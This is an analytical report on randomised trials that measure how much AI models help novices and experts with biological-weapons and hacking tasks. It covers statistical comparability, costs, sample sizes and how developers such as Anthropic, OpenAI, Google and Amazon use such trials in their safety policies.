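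| Anthropic, Opus 4, 2025 | Novices, 8 to 10 per group | Internet | Weapons-acquisition plan | Up to 2 days | Rubric marks | 63% with the model, 25% without |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 staff new to lab work | Internet (5 people) | Making a protein in bacteria | 3 days | Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 with the model, 3 of 5 without |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet (76 people) | Three core laboratory tasks | 8 weeks | Completed all three | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
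| Scale AI, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet (some people worked both ways) | Biology questions and computer tasks | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Correct answers | About 17% with models, 5% without |
| RAND, 2026 | 157 novices and technical people | No AI tools (half) | Hacking in linked steps | 8 hours | Completed the chain | Easiest chain: novices +18 points, technical people +5 |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | 18 biologists | Internet (6 people) | Virology protocol | 16 hours | Critical failures and quality | 4.3 failures with the model; better protocols than the control group |

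Only Anthropic's two trials and Scale AI's provide fairly strong evidence of a real difference. In the others, chance could explain most or all of the gap.

### Why the headline ratios cannot be ranked

The trials' published ratios measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the trials. Scale AI's 4.16 is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer, the 2.53 from Anthropic's Opus 4 trial is a ratio of average marks, and Active Site's 0.79 is a ratio of the shares of people who finished. RAND's hacking trial reported a ratio for speed, with novices who finished a challenge doing so 2.2 times faster with AI.

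A different formula can reverse the order of the two trials. Scale AI's participants gained 12 percentage points and Anthropic's gained 38. Treating Anthropic's marks as probabilities would give an odds ratio of 5.1, higher than Scale AI's 4.16. That 5.1 has no real meaning, because marks are not probabilities. Ranking the trials by the figures each team reported has no real meaning either, because the order depends on which formula each team used.

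The largest possible ratio in each trial also depends on how well the control arm did. Perfect results in the model arm would have multiplied accuracy by about 20 in Scale AI's trial, but marks by only four in Anthropic's and success at growing cells by only 1.8 in Active Site's.

Comparing confidence intervals can mislead when the units differ. Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply success on a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Zhang and colleagues, who tested help with answering questions, reported an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, which becomes about 2.4 to 5.3 when converted to a ratio of accuracies. The converted interval overlaps slightly with the first, so the gap of 0.01 between the published intervals doesn't prove that models help more with questions than with laboratory work. The central estimates are still far apart after the conversion.

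Ratios are comparable when the task, the scoring and the control arm's tools are the same, as they apparently were for Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70) and Opus 4 (2.53). Otherwise, it is safer to compare what each trial found in its own terms.

### More gain on questions than at the bench

The results differ by task. Models clearly helped people answer biology questions. On written plans, the results range from no measurable gain in RAND's 2024 trial to a large gain in scores in Anthropic's trials, though nobody in those trials produced a plan or protocol free of critical failures. At the bench, the measured gain was small and uncertain. In its commentary on Active Site's laboratory trial, METR notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in that trial had o3, but it didn't noticeably raise the number who finished.

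Newer models may partly explain why results on written plans improved between 2023 and 2025, but they can't explain the gap between results on questions and results in the laboratory. Scale AI's trial, which used questions, and Active Site's laboratory trial ran at about the same time with much the same models. If anything, the laboratory participants had slightly better models, because Opus 4 was available throughout their trial and few of Scale AI's participants used it.

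Trial size is not a good explanation either. A small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't necessarily lower it, and Anthropic found its 38-point gain with about nine people per group. Active Site's trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate, but it probably would not have missed a 3.5-fold increase like the one in Scale AI's accuracy figures, which is well outside the Active Site trial's interval.

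Users' skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. Some of Scale AI's participants had experience of testing models or writing prompts, which may have helped them. But the people who answered its written questions mostly had backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, while half of Active Site's participants came from biological subjects. If knowing some biology helps people use a model well, Active Site's laboratory group should have gained more. Neither trial varied how much AI training participants received, so neither can show how much skill with AI mattered.

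The type of task seems to explain most of the pattern, but it includes several differences, one of which is scoring. Anthropic gave credit for each part of a plan, whereas Active Site's main outcome required success on three separate tasks. If Active Site had instead given one mark for each of its five tasks, the model-assisted arm would have averaged 39% and the control arm 34%, a ratio of 1.15 instead of 0.79. That is still far from 2.5, so scoring accounts for only part of the gap.

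The distinction between written work and laboratory work is also not clear-cut. Many of Active Site's participants failed at DNA assembly because they had chosen the wrong materials, a mistake they made at a computer. One of Scale AI's exercises, Long-Form Virology, involved no laboratory work, yet it showed no gain. That result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. A trial could separate planning from execution by having the same people write a plan, grading it, and then watching them carry it out, but none of the nine trials did this.

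### What practitioners worry about

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them, out of 53 they had approached. All but one of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews were randomised trials, and seven concerned worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect the experience of outside researchers. Paskov and colleagues describe eight problems that are directly relevant to the trials in the table.

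The trials' most basic limitation is that each covers a narrow set of tasks. An interviewee who was designing a hacking study worried that if its practice networks didn't resemble real ones, nobody would care about the uplift it measured. The same concern applies to biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, that the operational side of a biological attack is less well understood than the laboratory side. Interviewees recommended that organisations share a library of standard tasks. They also recommended that researchers ask specialists before a trial how well its task represents the threat and what each possible result would mean.

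The choice of control matters as much. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had code-completion software before they had AI assistants, so the measured benefit of an assistant depends on whether the control group keeps that software. In Active Site's trial, neither arm could email an expert or post a question on a forum. This kept the comparison fair, but a real novice who could ask a person for help might need a model less. Paskov and colleagues report proposals for standard sets of control tools and for each study to state which existing way of working the model would replace.

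Recruits are also imperfect stand-ins for attackers. Researchers settle for substitutes even in harmless fields. One team studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers can report results separately for different kinds of people, or reweight them to resemble the population they care about. Another suggestion is to treat a product's staggered release as a natural experiment, comparing customers who have it with customers still waiting. That could work for lawyers, but there is no good remedy for attackers, because no company can observe a representative sample of terrorists.

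Differences in participants' skill with AI can distort a trial if one arm happens to contain better users, and they limit who the results apply to. Interviewees suggested measuring this skill at recruitment, balancing the arms for it and offering training. Training may not be enough, since some of Active Site's participants hardly used the models after being trained. One interviewee thought a deeper problem was confusing how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use the same model after several more years of practice. A trial with beginners mostly measures the former.

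The only problem that Paskov and colleagues class as specific to language models is that the model can change during the study. The interviewee planning the hacking study found that a model had begun refusing more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If all participants get an update at once, the two arms remain comparable, but the result applies to a changing service rather than a single model. If participants get different versions, the trial mixes several treatments. Developers can prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a frozen version until the study ends.

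Control participants may also use AI secretly. One interviewee noted that patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug themselves, but anyone can open a chatbot. If a tenth of Scale AI's control arm had done so and benefited fully, the arm's accuracy would have risen from 5% to a little over 6%, and the measured ratio would have fallen from about 3.5 to 2.8. Active Site reduced this risk by supplying the laptops and keeping the arms in separate rooms. Interviewees also suggested an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. A bonus for success would make participants try harder but would also give those in the control arm a reason to cheat.

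All these problems are harder for outsiders to judge when researchers withhold their methods. One interviewee complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Anthropic similarly doesn't explain its "±" figures. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details only to approved readers and having an advisory board decide what is safe to publish, as Active Site's board did. Researchers can also put a right to publish in their contracts, but a team that depends on a developer for model access may not be able to insist on it.

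The last problem is expectation effects, which blind grading can't remove. In Scale AI's trial, people with models were more confident than the control arm at every check. Giving the control arm an older, weaker model might come closer to a placebo, because everyone would expect some help from AI. But the trial would then measure the newer model's advantage over the older one, not over the internet.

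### A moving baseline

A developer has to decide what to compare a new model with. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control, the comparison group within a study, from the baseline, the reference point for judging results across studies and over time. In the first trials, the internet without AI served as both. Search engines now show AI summaries, which researchers have to block to recreate the internet of a few years ago.

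If each new model is compared only with the previous one, a large cumulative change can go unnoticed, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose 5% of novices can do a task unaided, and each of five successive models multiplies the success rate by 1.3. Each comparison would show a modest improvement, but the rate would have risen to almost 19%. A trial would also need more than 4,000 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the first step, from 5% to 6.5%.

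Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic judged the help a model gave against the tools available in 2023, so a model couldn't escape stricter safeguards merely because an earlier model, or a competitor's, was already almost as dangerous. This rule is sensible for tracking the total risk from AI. It is less useful for estimating what one developer's safeguards would achieve, because an attacker blocked from a new model might get nearly the same help from an older one that anyone can download.

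A 2023 baseline also becomes harder to reproduce each year. Researchers can take away the chatbots but not participants' experience with them, and people used to asking a chatbot may have become worse at searching without one. One interviewee noted that even the same people would perform differently six months later. Two control arms would help, one with no AI and one with the best model that anyone can freely download. Comparing the new model with the no-AI arm would estimate how far AI has raised the danger overall, and comparing it with the downloadable model would estimate how much the new model adds.

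Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026). Two trials run a year apart may therefore use different baselines and inform decisions made under different rules.

### Novices or experts?

Some critics object that trials with novices study the wrong people. Someone with partial expertise knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a model could make that person dangerous well before it could do the same for a beginner. A developer that waits for novices to succeed would get its warning too late. Two past attacks give this view some support. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made enough sarin to kill 14 people in Tokyo in 1995, but according to a researcher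 quoted by Transformer, its members had not worked out how to release it effectively. A model might supply this kind of missing knowledge to people who already have most of the skills.

The trials don't settle whether experts gain more than novices. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, but the experts used a less restricted model, and in the hacking trials novices usually gained more. Whether a model brings people to the level an attack requires matters more than how much they gain. If an attack needs a score of 90 and a model raises a novice from 10 to 50 and a specialist from 80 to 92, the novice gains far more, but only the specialist can carry out the attack. A trial that reports uplift without showing how close people came to success can therefore mislead readers about which group poses the greater risk.

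Still, there are good reasons to test novices, mainly that there are so many of them. According to Transformer, the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, or about 300,000 over three decades. The country has roughly 270 million adults. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 270 potential attackers among all adults and, on average, less than one among the people with doctorates. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University adds in the article that having the skills to use a bioweapon doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries instead about "malicious (but otherwise average) people" who could rent a powerful AI.

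On these figures, specialists would be the greater danger only if each were at least 900 times as likely to succeed as a novice. A gap that large is possible because a real attack has many more stages than the trials test. In Active Site's control arm, 6.6% of participants completed the core tasks, so a specialist who never failed would succeed about 15 times as often. If specialists had that same advantage at each of three stages, they would be more than 3,000 times as likely to complete all three. The argument from numbers is therefore a good reason to study novices, but it doesn't justify ignoring experts.

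Developers also test less-skilled people because their risk thresholds refer to such people. Anthropic justified the lower weapons threshold in its 2025 policy by arguing that helping people with basic technical backgrounds could greatly increase the number of people able to cause damage with such weapons. A trial with specialists can't show whether a model has reached that threshold. The English and film graduates who answered Scale AI's questions aren't ideal participants for testing it either, because the threshold assumes some technical training.

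The same policy also had a higher threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes with expert teams. A trained biologist working alone falls between the two thresholds, with more skill than the lower one describes and far fewer resources than the programmes covered by the higher one. Anthropic's recent trials recruited such biologists, but only for written work. None of the nine trials compared experienced biologists' laboratory work with and without a model. One difficulty with such a trial is that experts differ from each other much more than beginners do, so small groups would be badly matched. Having each biologist work both with and without the model would largely solve this.

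## What a trial costs compared with an automated test

A trial with human participants does not always cost more to create than an automated test. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. In his commentary for METR, Righetti puts the cost of two leading automated biology tests at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

A developer can rerun an automated test on its next model in hours. When RAND gave its hacking challenges to an AI agent, each took under an hour and the whole set cost less than $20. Anthropic ran an RNA sequence design test eight times on Claude Mythos Preview, with a two-hour limit on each run, and compared the results with scores a biotechnology company had already collected from 57 people. A new trial, by contrast, needs new participants. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study didn't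 try some other model, which would mean recruiting another group.

Active Site's budget comes to about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. Hong and colleagues report that participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average. That makes about 22,600 hours in total, at a cost of about $84 per participant-hour.

### What the money buys

Participants' pay was probably roughly a quarter of that total, or about $450,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. The rest paid for the staff, space and checks that make a hands-on trial safe and its result believable.

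| Item | What Active Site arranged | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An ethics board and a biosafety committee reviewed the plan and every change to it | New tasks |
| Security | Outside experts judged whether publishing the results was safe | More sensitive tasks |
| Piloting | Trial runs of the tasks | New tasks |
| Recruitment | Advertising, screening and AI training | More participants |
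| Laboratory | A full set of equipment and separate rooms for the two arms | More participants at once |
| Supervision | Safety officers in the laboratory throughout | More sessions |
| Control of tools | Laptops and phones with site blocking and activity logs | More participants |
| Blind grading | Couriers, coded samples and DNA sequencing within a day | More attempts |

The first three items are mostly fixed costs, and a team that repeated the same tasks could reuse much of the work. The other five grow with the size of the trial.

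Righetti says most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. That is true if the same people get a wider choice of models, as they did when GPT-5 came out during the trial. Measuring the new model's effect separately would require another arm of about 75 people, with their own bench space and supervision.

Righetti considers finding staff a bigger obstacle than money, especially people who can run the daily operations. The trial took four people's full attention for over a year, although participants were in the laboratory for only eight weeks. He expects later trials to take less time because the team has solved many of the practical problems. He also expects some future trials to be harder, such as those testing whether AI helps teams of experts with novel designs, because experts are harder to recruit and success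 at original research is harder to define.

A new team might also pay more than Active Site did. Hong and colleagues thank about ten companies for help with recruitment, space, equipment and daily operations, and some of that help may have been free or discounted.

### Small effects need large trials

The table applies the formula that Active Site's planners used, with the same 90% power, to other success rates and effects.

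| Success rate without the model | People per arm to detect a tripling | A doubling | A 1.5-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 88 | 320 |
| 10% | 67 | 220 | 750 |
| 5% | 150 | 470 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 840 | 2,500 | 8,500 |

Halving the base rate slightly more than doubles the number of people needed, because a group with few successes provides little information. Detecting a 1.5-fold increase instead of a doubling takes about three and a half times as many people. Active Site planned its trial to detect roughly the doubling in the top row, but its control arm's success rate turned out to be close to that of the 5% row.

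Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% would take about 940 people in total. At $12,400 each, the trial would cost $11.7 million. If three quarters of Active Site's budget went to fixed costs, the cost would be closer to $4 million. Time might be a tighter limit than money. A laboratory that takes about 150 people for eight weeks would need to run six groups in succession. That would take almost a year, and the models would change in the meantime.

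Stricter statistical standards require more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Under Active Site's original assumptions, that threshold would raise the requirement from 75 people per arm to about 130. Also adopting the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would raise it to about 155.

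If researchers adopted the stricter threshold but kept 75 people per arm, their chance of detecting the expected effect would fall from 90% to about 63%. In a safety trial, the stricter threshold isn't worth that loss. The guidelines cover all kinds of AI trials, and they soften the rule by recommending that researchers describe evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

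Hong and colleagues suggest running a larger pilot to estimate the base rate better, which can prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose 30 people had first attempted Active Site's core tasks without models, which would have cost about $370,000 at the trial's average cost per person. At the true success rate of about 6.6%, there was roughly a two-in-three chance that at most two of them would succeed. That result would have cast serious doubt on the planners' assumed rate of 18.8%, at which so few successes would occur only 6% of the time. Active Site could then have chosen easier tasks or a longer trial before spending the rest of its budget.

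### Release schedules

According to Righetti, AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing training and planning a release. Four new frontier models came out while his trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic alone had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

A developer may have little time to run a trial before it publishes a model's system card. Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. An eight-week trial that began on 24 February would still have been running.

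Anthropic's own trials are short enough to fit in before a model's release. The latest round of the virology protocol trial took at most 448 hours of work across its 28 biologists, about 2% of Active Site's figure. Even so, human trials and red teaming take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It chose the snapshot partly by its automated scores, and says it is confident from those scores that the snapshot's dangerous abilities were comparable to the final model's.

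This is a reasonable compromise, but the trial's relevance then depends on the automated tests it is supposed to supplement. For example, if the last weeks of training made the model better at helping a confused user, the automated scores might not show it.

A developer can also make a trial so small that it is of little use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a comparison in which groups of ten novices wrote plans with either a pre-launch version of Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Beam's developers acknowledge that the result was not statistically significant, yet conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody worked without a model and the groups were too small to rule out a large benefit.

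### Automated tests wear out

An automated test offers strong reassurance that a model is safe only while models score below experts. Once they score higher, researchers need other evidence of what a novice could do with the model. Righetti points out that models beat most biology tests within months, which raises the cost per model cleared. A $2.9 million test that helped to clear ten models would cost $290,000 per model. If it helped to clear only two, it would cost $1.45 million per model, not far below the price of Active Site's trial.

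The Virology Capabilities Test could never clear the strongest models in this way, because o3 was already beating most virologists when SecureBio published the test in 2025. It can still track progress, but any test becomes less useful for that as scores approach the maximum. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, scores on Anthropic's two long virology tasks rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94. In the protocol trial, the average number of critical failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3 between the same two models. Chance may explain some of that fall, but the trial had far more room to show an improvement.

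Trials become outdated in a different way from automated tests. Active Site's result describes the models of mid-2025 and will become more dated, but its tasks are still hard enough to reuse, since only about 6% of participants completed the core set. Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the method.

### Ways to save

The simplest way to save money is to share the bill. Righetti suggests that AI companies pool their contributions or that government AI institutes run the trials. Active Site's trial already worked partly like this, with grants from the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Five developers splitting $1.9 million would pay $380,000 each, less than the estimated cost of the Virology Capabilities Test. Regular shared funding would also keep an experienced team together, which matters more if staff are the main shortage. Because the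 companies would be paying to have their own models tested, such a trial would need protections like Active Site's against interference.

Testing several models in one trial takes fewer participants than testing them separately because the models can share a control arm. With 75 people per arm, three separate trials would need 450 people, while one trial with three model arms and one control arm would need 300. Active Site reduced the number further by giving the participants in one arm access to every model. That design can show whether the current generation of models helps novices, but not which model is responsible, so a developer could not use it to decide on safeguards for one product.

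Reusing an old control arm, such as Active Site's 76 controls from 2025, would save more money but make the comparison too unreliable to be worth it. People given a new model might differ from the old controls in ways that random assignment would normally balance, and the controls' true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14.5%. Adding people to the new group would not narrow that range. If 14% of the new group succeeded, the result would be consistent with anything from no uplift to more than a fourfold increase.

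Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from automated scores, using past trials to work out how much weight each score deserves. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction for a new model crossed a set limit. But each trial supplies only one data point per model. For one of Anthropic's virus-reconstruction tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues list three ratios: 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Three points are barely enough to fit a line to one automated score, let alone several. The method would also have to account for why models that beat virologists on written questions hardly helped novices in the laboratory.

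Simulated users, which are language models that play participants, could save the most. They are most useful before a trial starts. An interviewee from an AI company suggested to Paskov and colleagues that AI agents could take part in pilots and expose badly designed tasks. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes such a tool for behavioural studies. The tool creates 50 fictional participants, each with a biography written without knowledge of the study, and lets researchers read their reasoning to see whether they all understood a question the same way. A check like this might have caught the missing instructions in Scale AI's Long-Form Virology exercise.

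Replacing the participants with simulated people is much riskier. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) explains that changing what a simulated person receives can also change who the model imagines that person to be. A simulated novice with an AI assistant might become younger or more technically minded than one without. The two arms would then contain different kinds of people, despite random assignment. The paper recommends checking outcomes that the treatment cannot affect, such as the novice's years of schooling. If those differ between the arms, the comparison is unsound. Specifying more of each person's traits in advance reduces the problem.

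In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about combining simulated and real participants. Researchers can measure how far the simulated answers differ from real people's answers and correct for the difference. Under explicit assumptions, this gives valid estimates that are more precise and cheaper than those from an experiment with real people alone.

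Simulating participants might work for trials with written questions, but a simulated novice must know no more than a real one, and *UnexpectedParrots* cites earlier research in which simulated participants were unrealistically accurate. If the simulated control arm knows too much biology, the trial will understate how much the model helps. In laboratory trials, simulation also leaves out the handling of cells and equipment, which automated tests already miss, so researchers would still need people to do that work.

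## When developers run a trial and when they do without

In principle, developers run a human trial only when less expensive evidence leaves them in doubt. They run automated tests on every new model. If a model scores clearly below a capability threshold, they can stop there, and if it scores clearly above, they can go straight to stronger safeguards. A trial is most relevant when a model scores too near the threshold for the tests to settle the question. Developers' written policies follow this logic only loosely, and companies often deal with near-threshold models without a trial.

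### What the written policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the tiers most explicitly. Before release, OpenAI puts every frontier model through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with preset scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has or has not reached the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" if it needs more evidence. OpenAI's examples of deep dives include expert red teaming and wet-lab studies by outside organisations.

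No test score obliges OpenAI to run a trial. The group can recommend safeguards as soon as a model exceeds the preset scores, or no further action if it falls short. Even a wet-lab study doesn't need a control arm. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests are still a good guide, but it gives no schedule for them. This much discretion is a little surprising, because OpenAI defines its "High" threshold for biology in terms of uplift. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with a basic technical background enough help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to create a known threat, and automated tests don't involve any such people.

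Google DeepMind's models fall under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model, and sets "alert thresholds" some way below the dangerous level. The gap is a safety buffer in case a model reaches the dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the dangerous level, with help from outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response. Most responses are mainly safeguards, but Google can also reset the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous. Evidence from human participants would be especially useful then, because Google would be overriding its own warning. Its account of the process mentions expert assessments but not uplift trials.

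In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to publish arguments instead. It will issue a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. That analysis may or may not include a trial, though the system card for Mythos 5 lists uplift trials among the kinds of evidence Anthropic gathers.

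Gupta and colleagues compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to work out what an uplift study should measure. They found that the frameworks largely agree that the users must be non-experts, that the model must help them produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and that the instruction must be of expert quality and make a material difference. These requirements would help a researcher design a trial, but they don't cover when a developer should run one.

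### How much a result can change

Developers should arguably have some discretion over whether to run a trial, because a trial sometimes can't change what they will do. Suppose a trial has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and a developer thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not. Out of 200 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 100 safe. The trial would flag about 80 of the dangerous ones and 5 of the safe ones, so 94% of the flagged models would be dangerous. Of the 115 models it cleared, 20, or 17%, would be dangerous. The table also shows this calculation for a developer who starts out nearly certain.

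| Chance that the model is dangerous | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 95% |

If a developer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1% before the trial, the model is still probably safe after a positive result, and a negative result still leaves it very probably dangerous if the starting estimate was 99%. The trial changes the estimate by the most percentage points when the developer starts out unsure, which is the assumption behind the tiered approach.

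A negative result is much weaker evidence when a trial has little chance of detecting a real effect. Because so few people succeeded in Active Site's laboratory trial, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer who thought it 50% likely that the model doubled those odds would still think it 40% likely after a negative result. Small trials of hard tasks therefore give developers little reassurance about the models for which they most need it.

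Whether a trial's result would change the developer's decision matters more than how far it moves the developer's estimate. Suppose a cautious company applies strong safeguards to any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, and its trial has 80% power. If the company puts the chance at 50% before the trial, it will apply the safeguards whatever the trial finds, because even a negative result lowers the chance only to 17%. The result can change the decision only if the initial estimate is between about 0.3% and 20%. To clear a model that starts at 50%, the trial would need 95% power, the minimum that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, which takes about 75% more participants than 80% power.

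A cautious developer may therefore find a trial most useful when it already thinks a model is probably safe. This differs from the usual view that trials are for settling cases where a model's safety is unclear.

The calculation simplifies real decisions. It treats a model as either dangerous or safe, but a model might give less uplift than the trial was designed to detect and still be worrying. It also leaves out the size of the measured effect, although a negative result with an estimate near zero is more reassuring than one that narrowly missed significance. It assumes that uplift on the proxy task means uplift on the real one. The starting probability is a judgement, so two developers could look at the same automated scores and disagree about whether a trial was worth running.

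### Applying safeguards without settling the question

A developer can skip the trial and treat a model near the threshold as though it had crossed it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and in 2026 it made this the default for CB-1, its threshold for known weapons.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said its models were in a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic had supported Active Site's trial to learn more, but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

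In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic says that once it has the necessary safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can then focus on the next threshold, which is why its recent trials recruited scientists instead of novices.

The default is quick, and it protects the public if the model turns out to be dangerous. But safeguards are imperfect, so the model's danger without them still matters. Anthropic describes the remaining CB-1 risk from Mythos 5 as low but not negligible. If the classifiers stop 99% of attempts, the danger from the other 1% depends on how much the model helps the people who get through, which an uplift trial would estimate.

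Applying safeguards by default also does little to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence it could take to governments and other companies. It now says that its own uncertainty makes a weak case for asking them to act. A company can reasonably protect its own model because it "cannot rule out" a danger, but a competitor will want stronger evidence before it pays for similar safeguards.

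The approach also depends on having affordable safeguards ready, and these may not exist at higher thresholds. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, but calls for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Because of that halt, classifying a model as "Critical" by default is a much bigger step, and better evidence is more valuable.

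An uplift trial would not have provided much of that evidence, because OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks concerns what a model can do without human intervention, or when given only a high-level goal.

### Relying on a stronger model's results

Anthropic has tended to run human trials on models that advance its frontier, such as Claude Mythos Preview, and to skip them for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It says it held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials, because Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. Mythos 5 then advanced the frontier in June, and Anthropic resumed the human exercises. It later reported only automated biology results for Claude Opus 5, which it said was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

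The automated scores for Opus 4.8 mostly support the inference.

| Automated test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| First long virology task | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| RNA design, median score | 6.84 | 8.98 |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |

Opus 4.8 did slightly better on one of these measures, predicting how well RNA sequences work. "Less capable overall" is therefore a judgement about the whole set of scores, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at something that matters to an attacker. Overall scores are also a less reliable guide to uplift than to the model's own abilities. A model that scores a little lower but explains itself better, or detects when a user is confused, could help novices more than a stronger model does, and none of the tests in the table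 would show this.

For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on the inference even more heavily. It did no dedicated chemical red teaming of Opus 4.8, and argued that the findings for Mythos Preview set an upper limit because the newer model did no better overall on the biology tests or an organic chemistry test.

Two models with the same abilities can also pose different risks if one is easier to access. Quartz (2026), a news site, reported that Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.7 at its release as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview, which the company had declined to release publicly. Anyone could use Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so a potential attacker was far more likely to have access to them than to the stronger model. Developers can therefore carry over a limit on what a model can do from one release to another, but not a judgement that the risk is acceptable. For this reason, Anthropic kept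 its classifiers and other CB-1 protections on Opus 4.8.

Clearing a model by comparison can also repeat an earlier mistake. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview rested partly on trials with ten or twelve biologists using the model. If that verdict was wrong, the company could have repeated the error for each weaker model it cleared this way. Comparison still makes sense for a model closely related to one the developer has studied well. Repeating a small trial on a slightly weaker model would add little, and the money would be better spent on a larger trial of the strongest one.

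### Who has reported a trial

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey listed a documented uplift trial only for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. Anthropic has since reported several more, and Amazon, which the survey did not cover, has reported one of the largest so far.

Gupta and colleagues describe Amazon's trial of an unreleased model. Amazon's recruiters invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 non-experts took part, planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In each field, one group wrote a plan with only the internet. A second group did the same on the first day, then revised the plan with the model on the second. A third group had the model from the start. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helps someone write a plan and improve an existing one. Specialists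 graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Amazon had defined material uplift beforehand. On at least one measure, both comparisons had to show a gain of at least a tenth of the scale that was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Before wider release, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the weakness and updated its content filters. Follow-up testing found that the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

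Few developers have documented this whole sequence, from preset criteria to a trial, a response and a retest. But Amazon's rule makes real uplift easy to miss because both comparisons must show a gain. If each had an independent 80% chance of detecting a gain on a given measure, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A negative result would then lower a 50% estimate of the chance of real uplift to about 27%, compared with 17% for a single comparison. A model might also help people improve plans without helping them write new ones, or the reverse. The model gave people some help in improving the operational side of chemical plans, but the result still counted as negative. The findings for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are therefore less reassuring than the size of the trial suggests.

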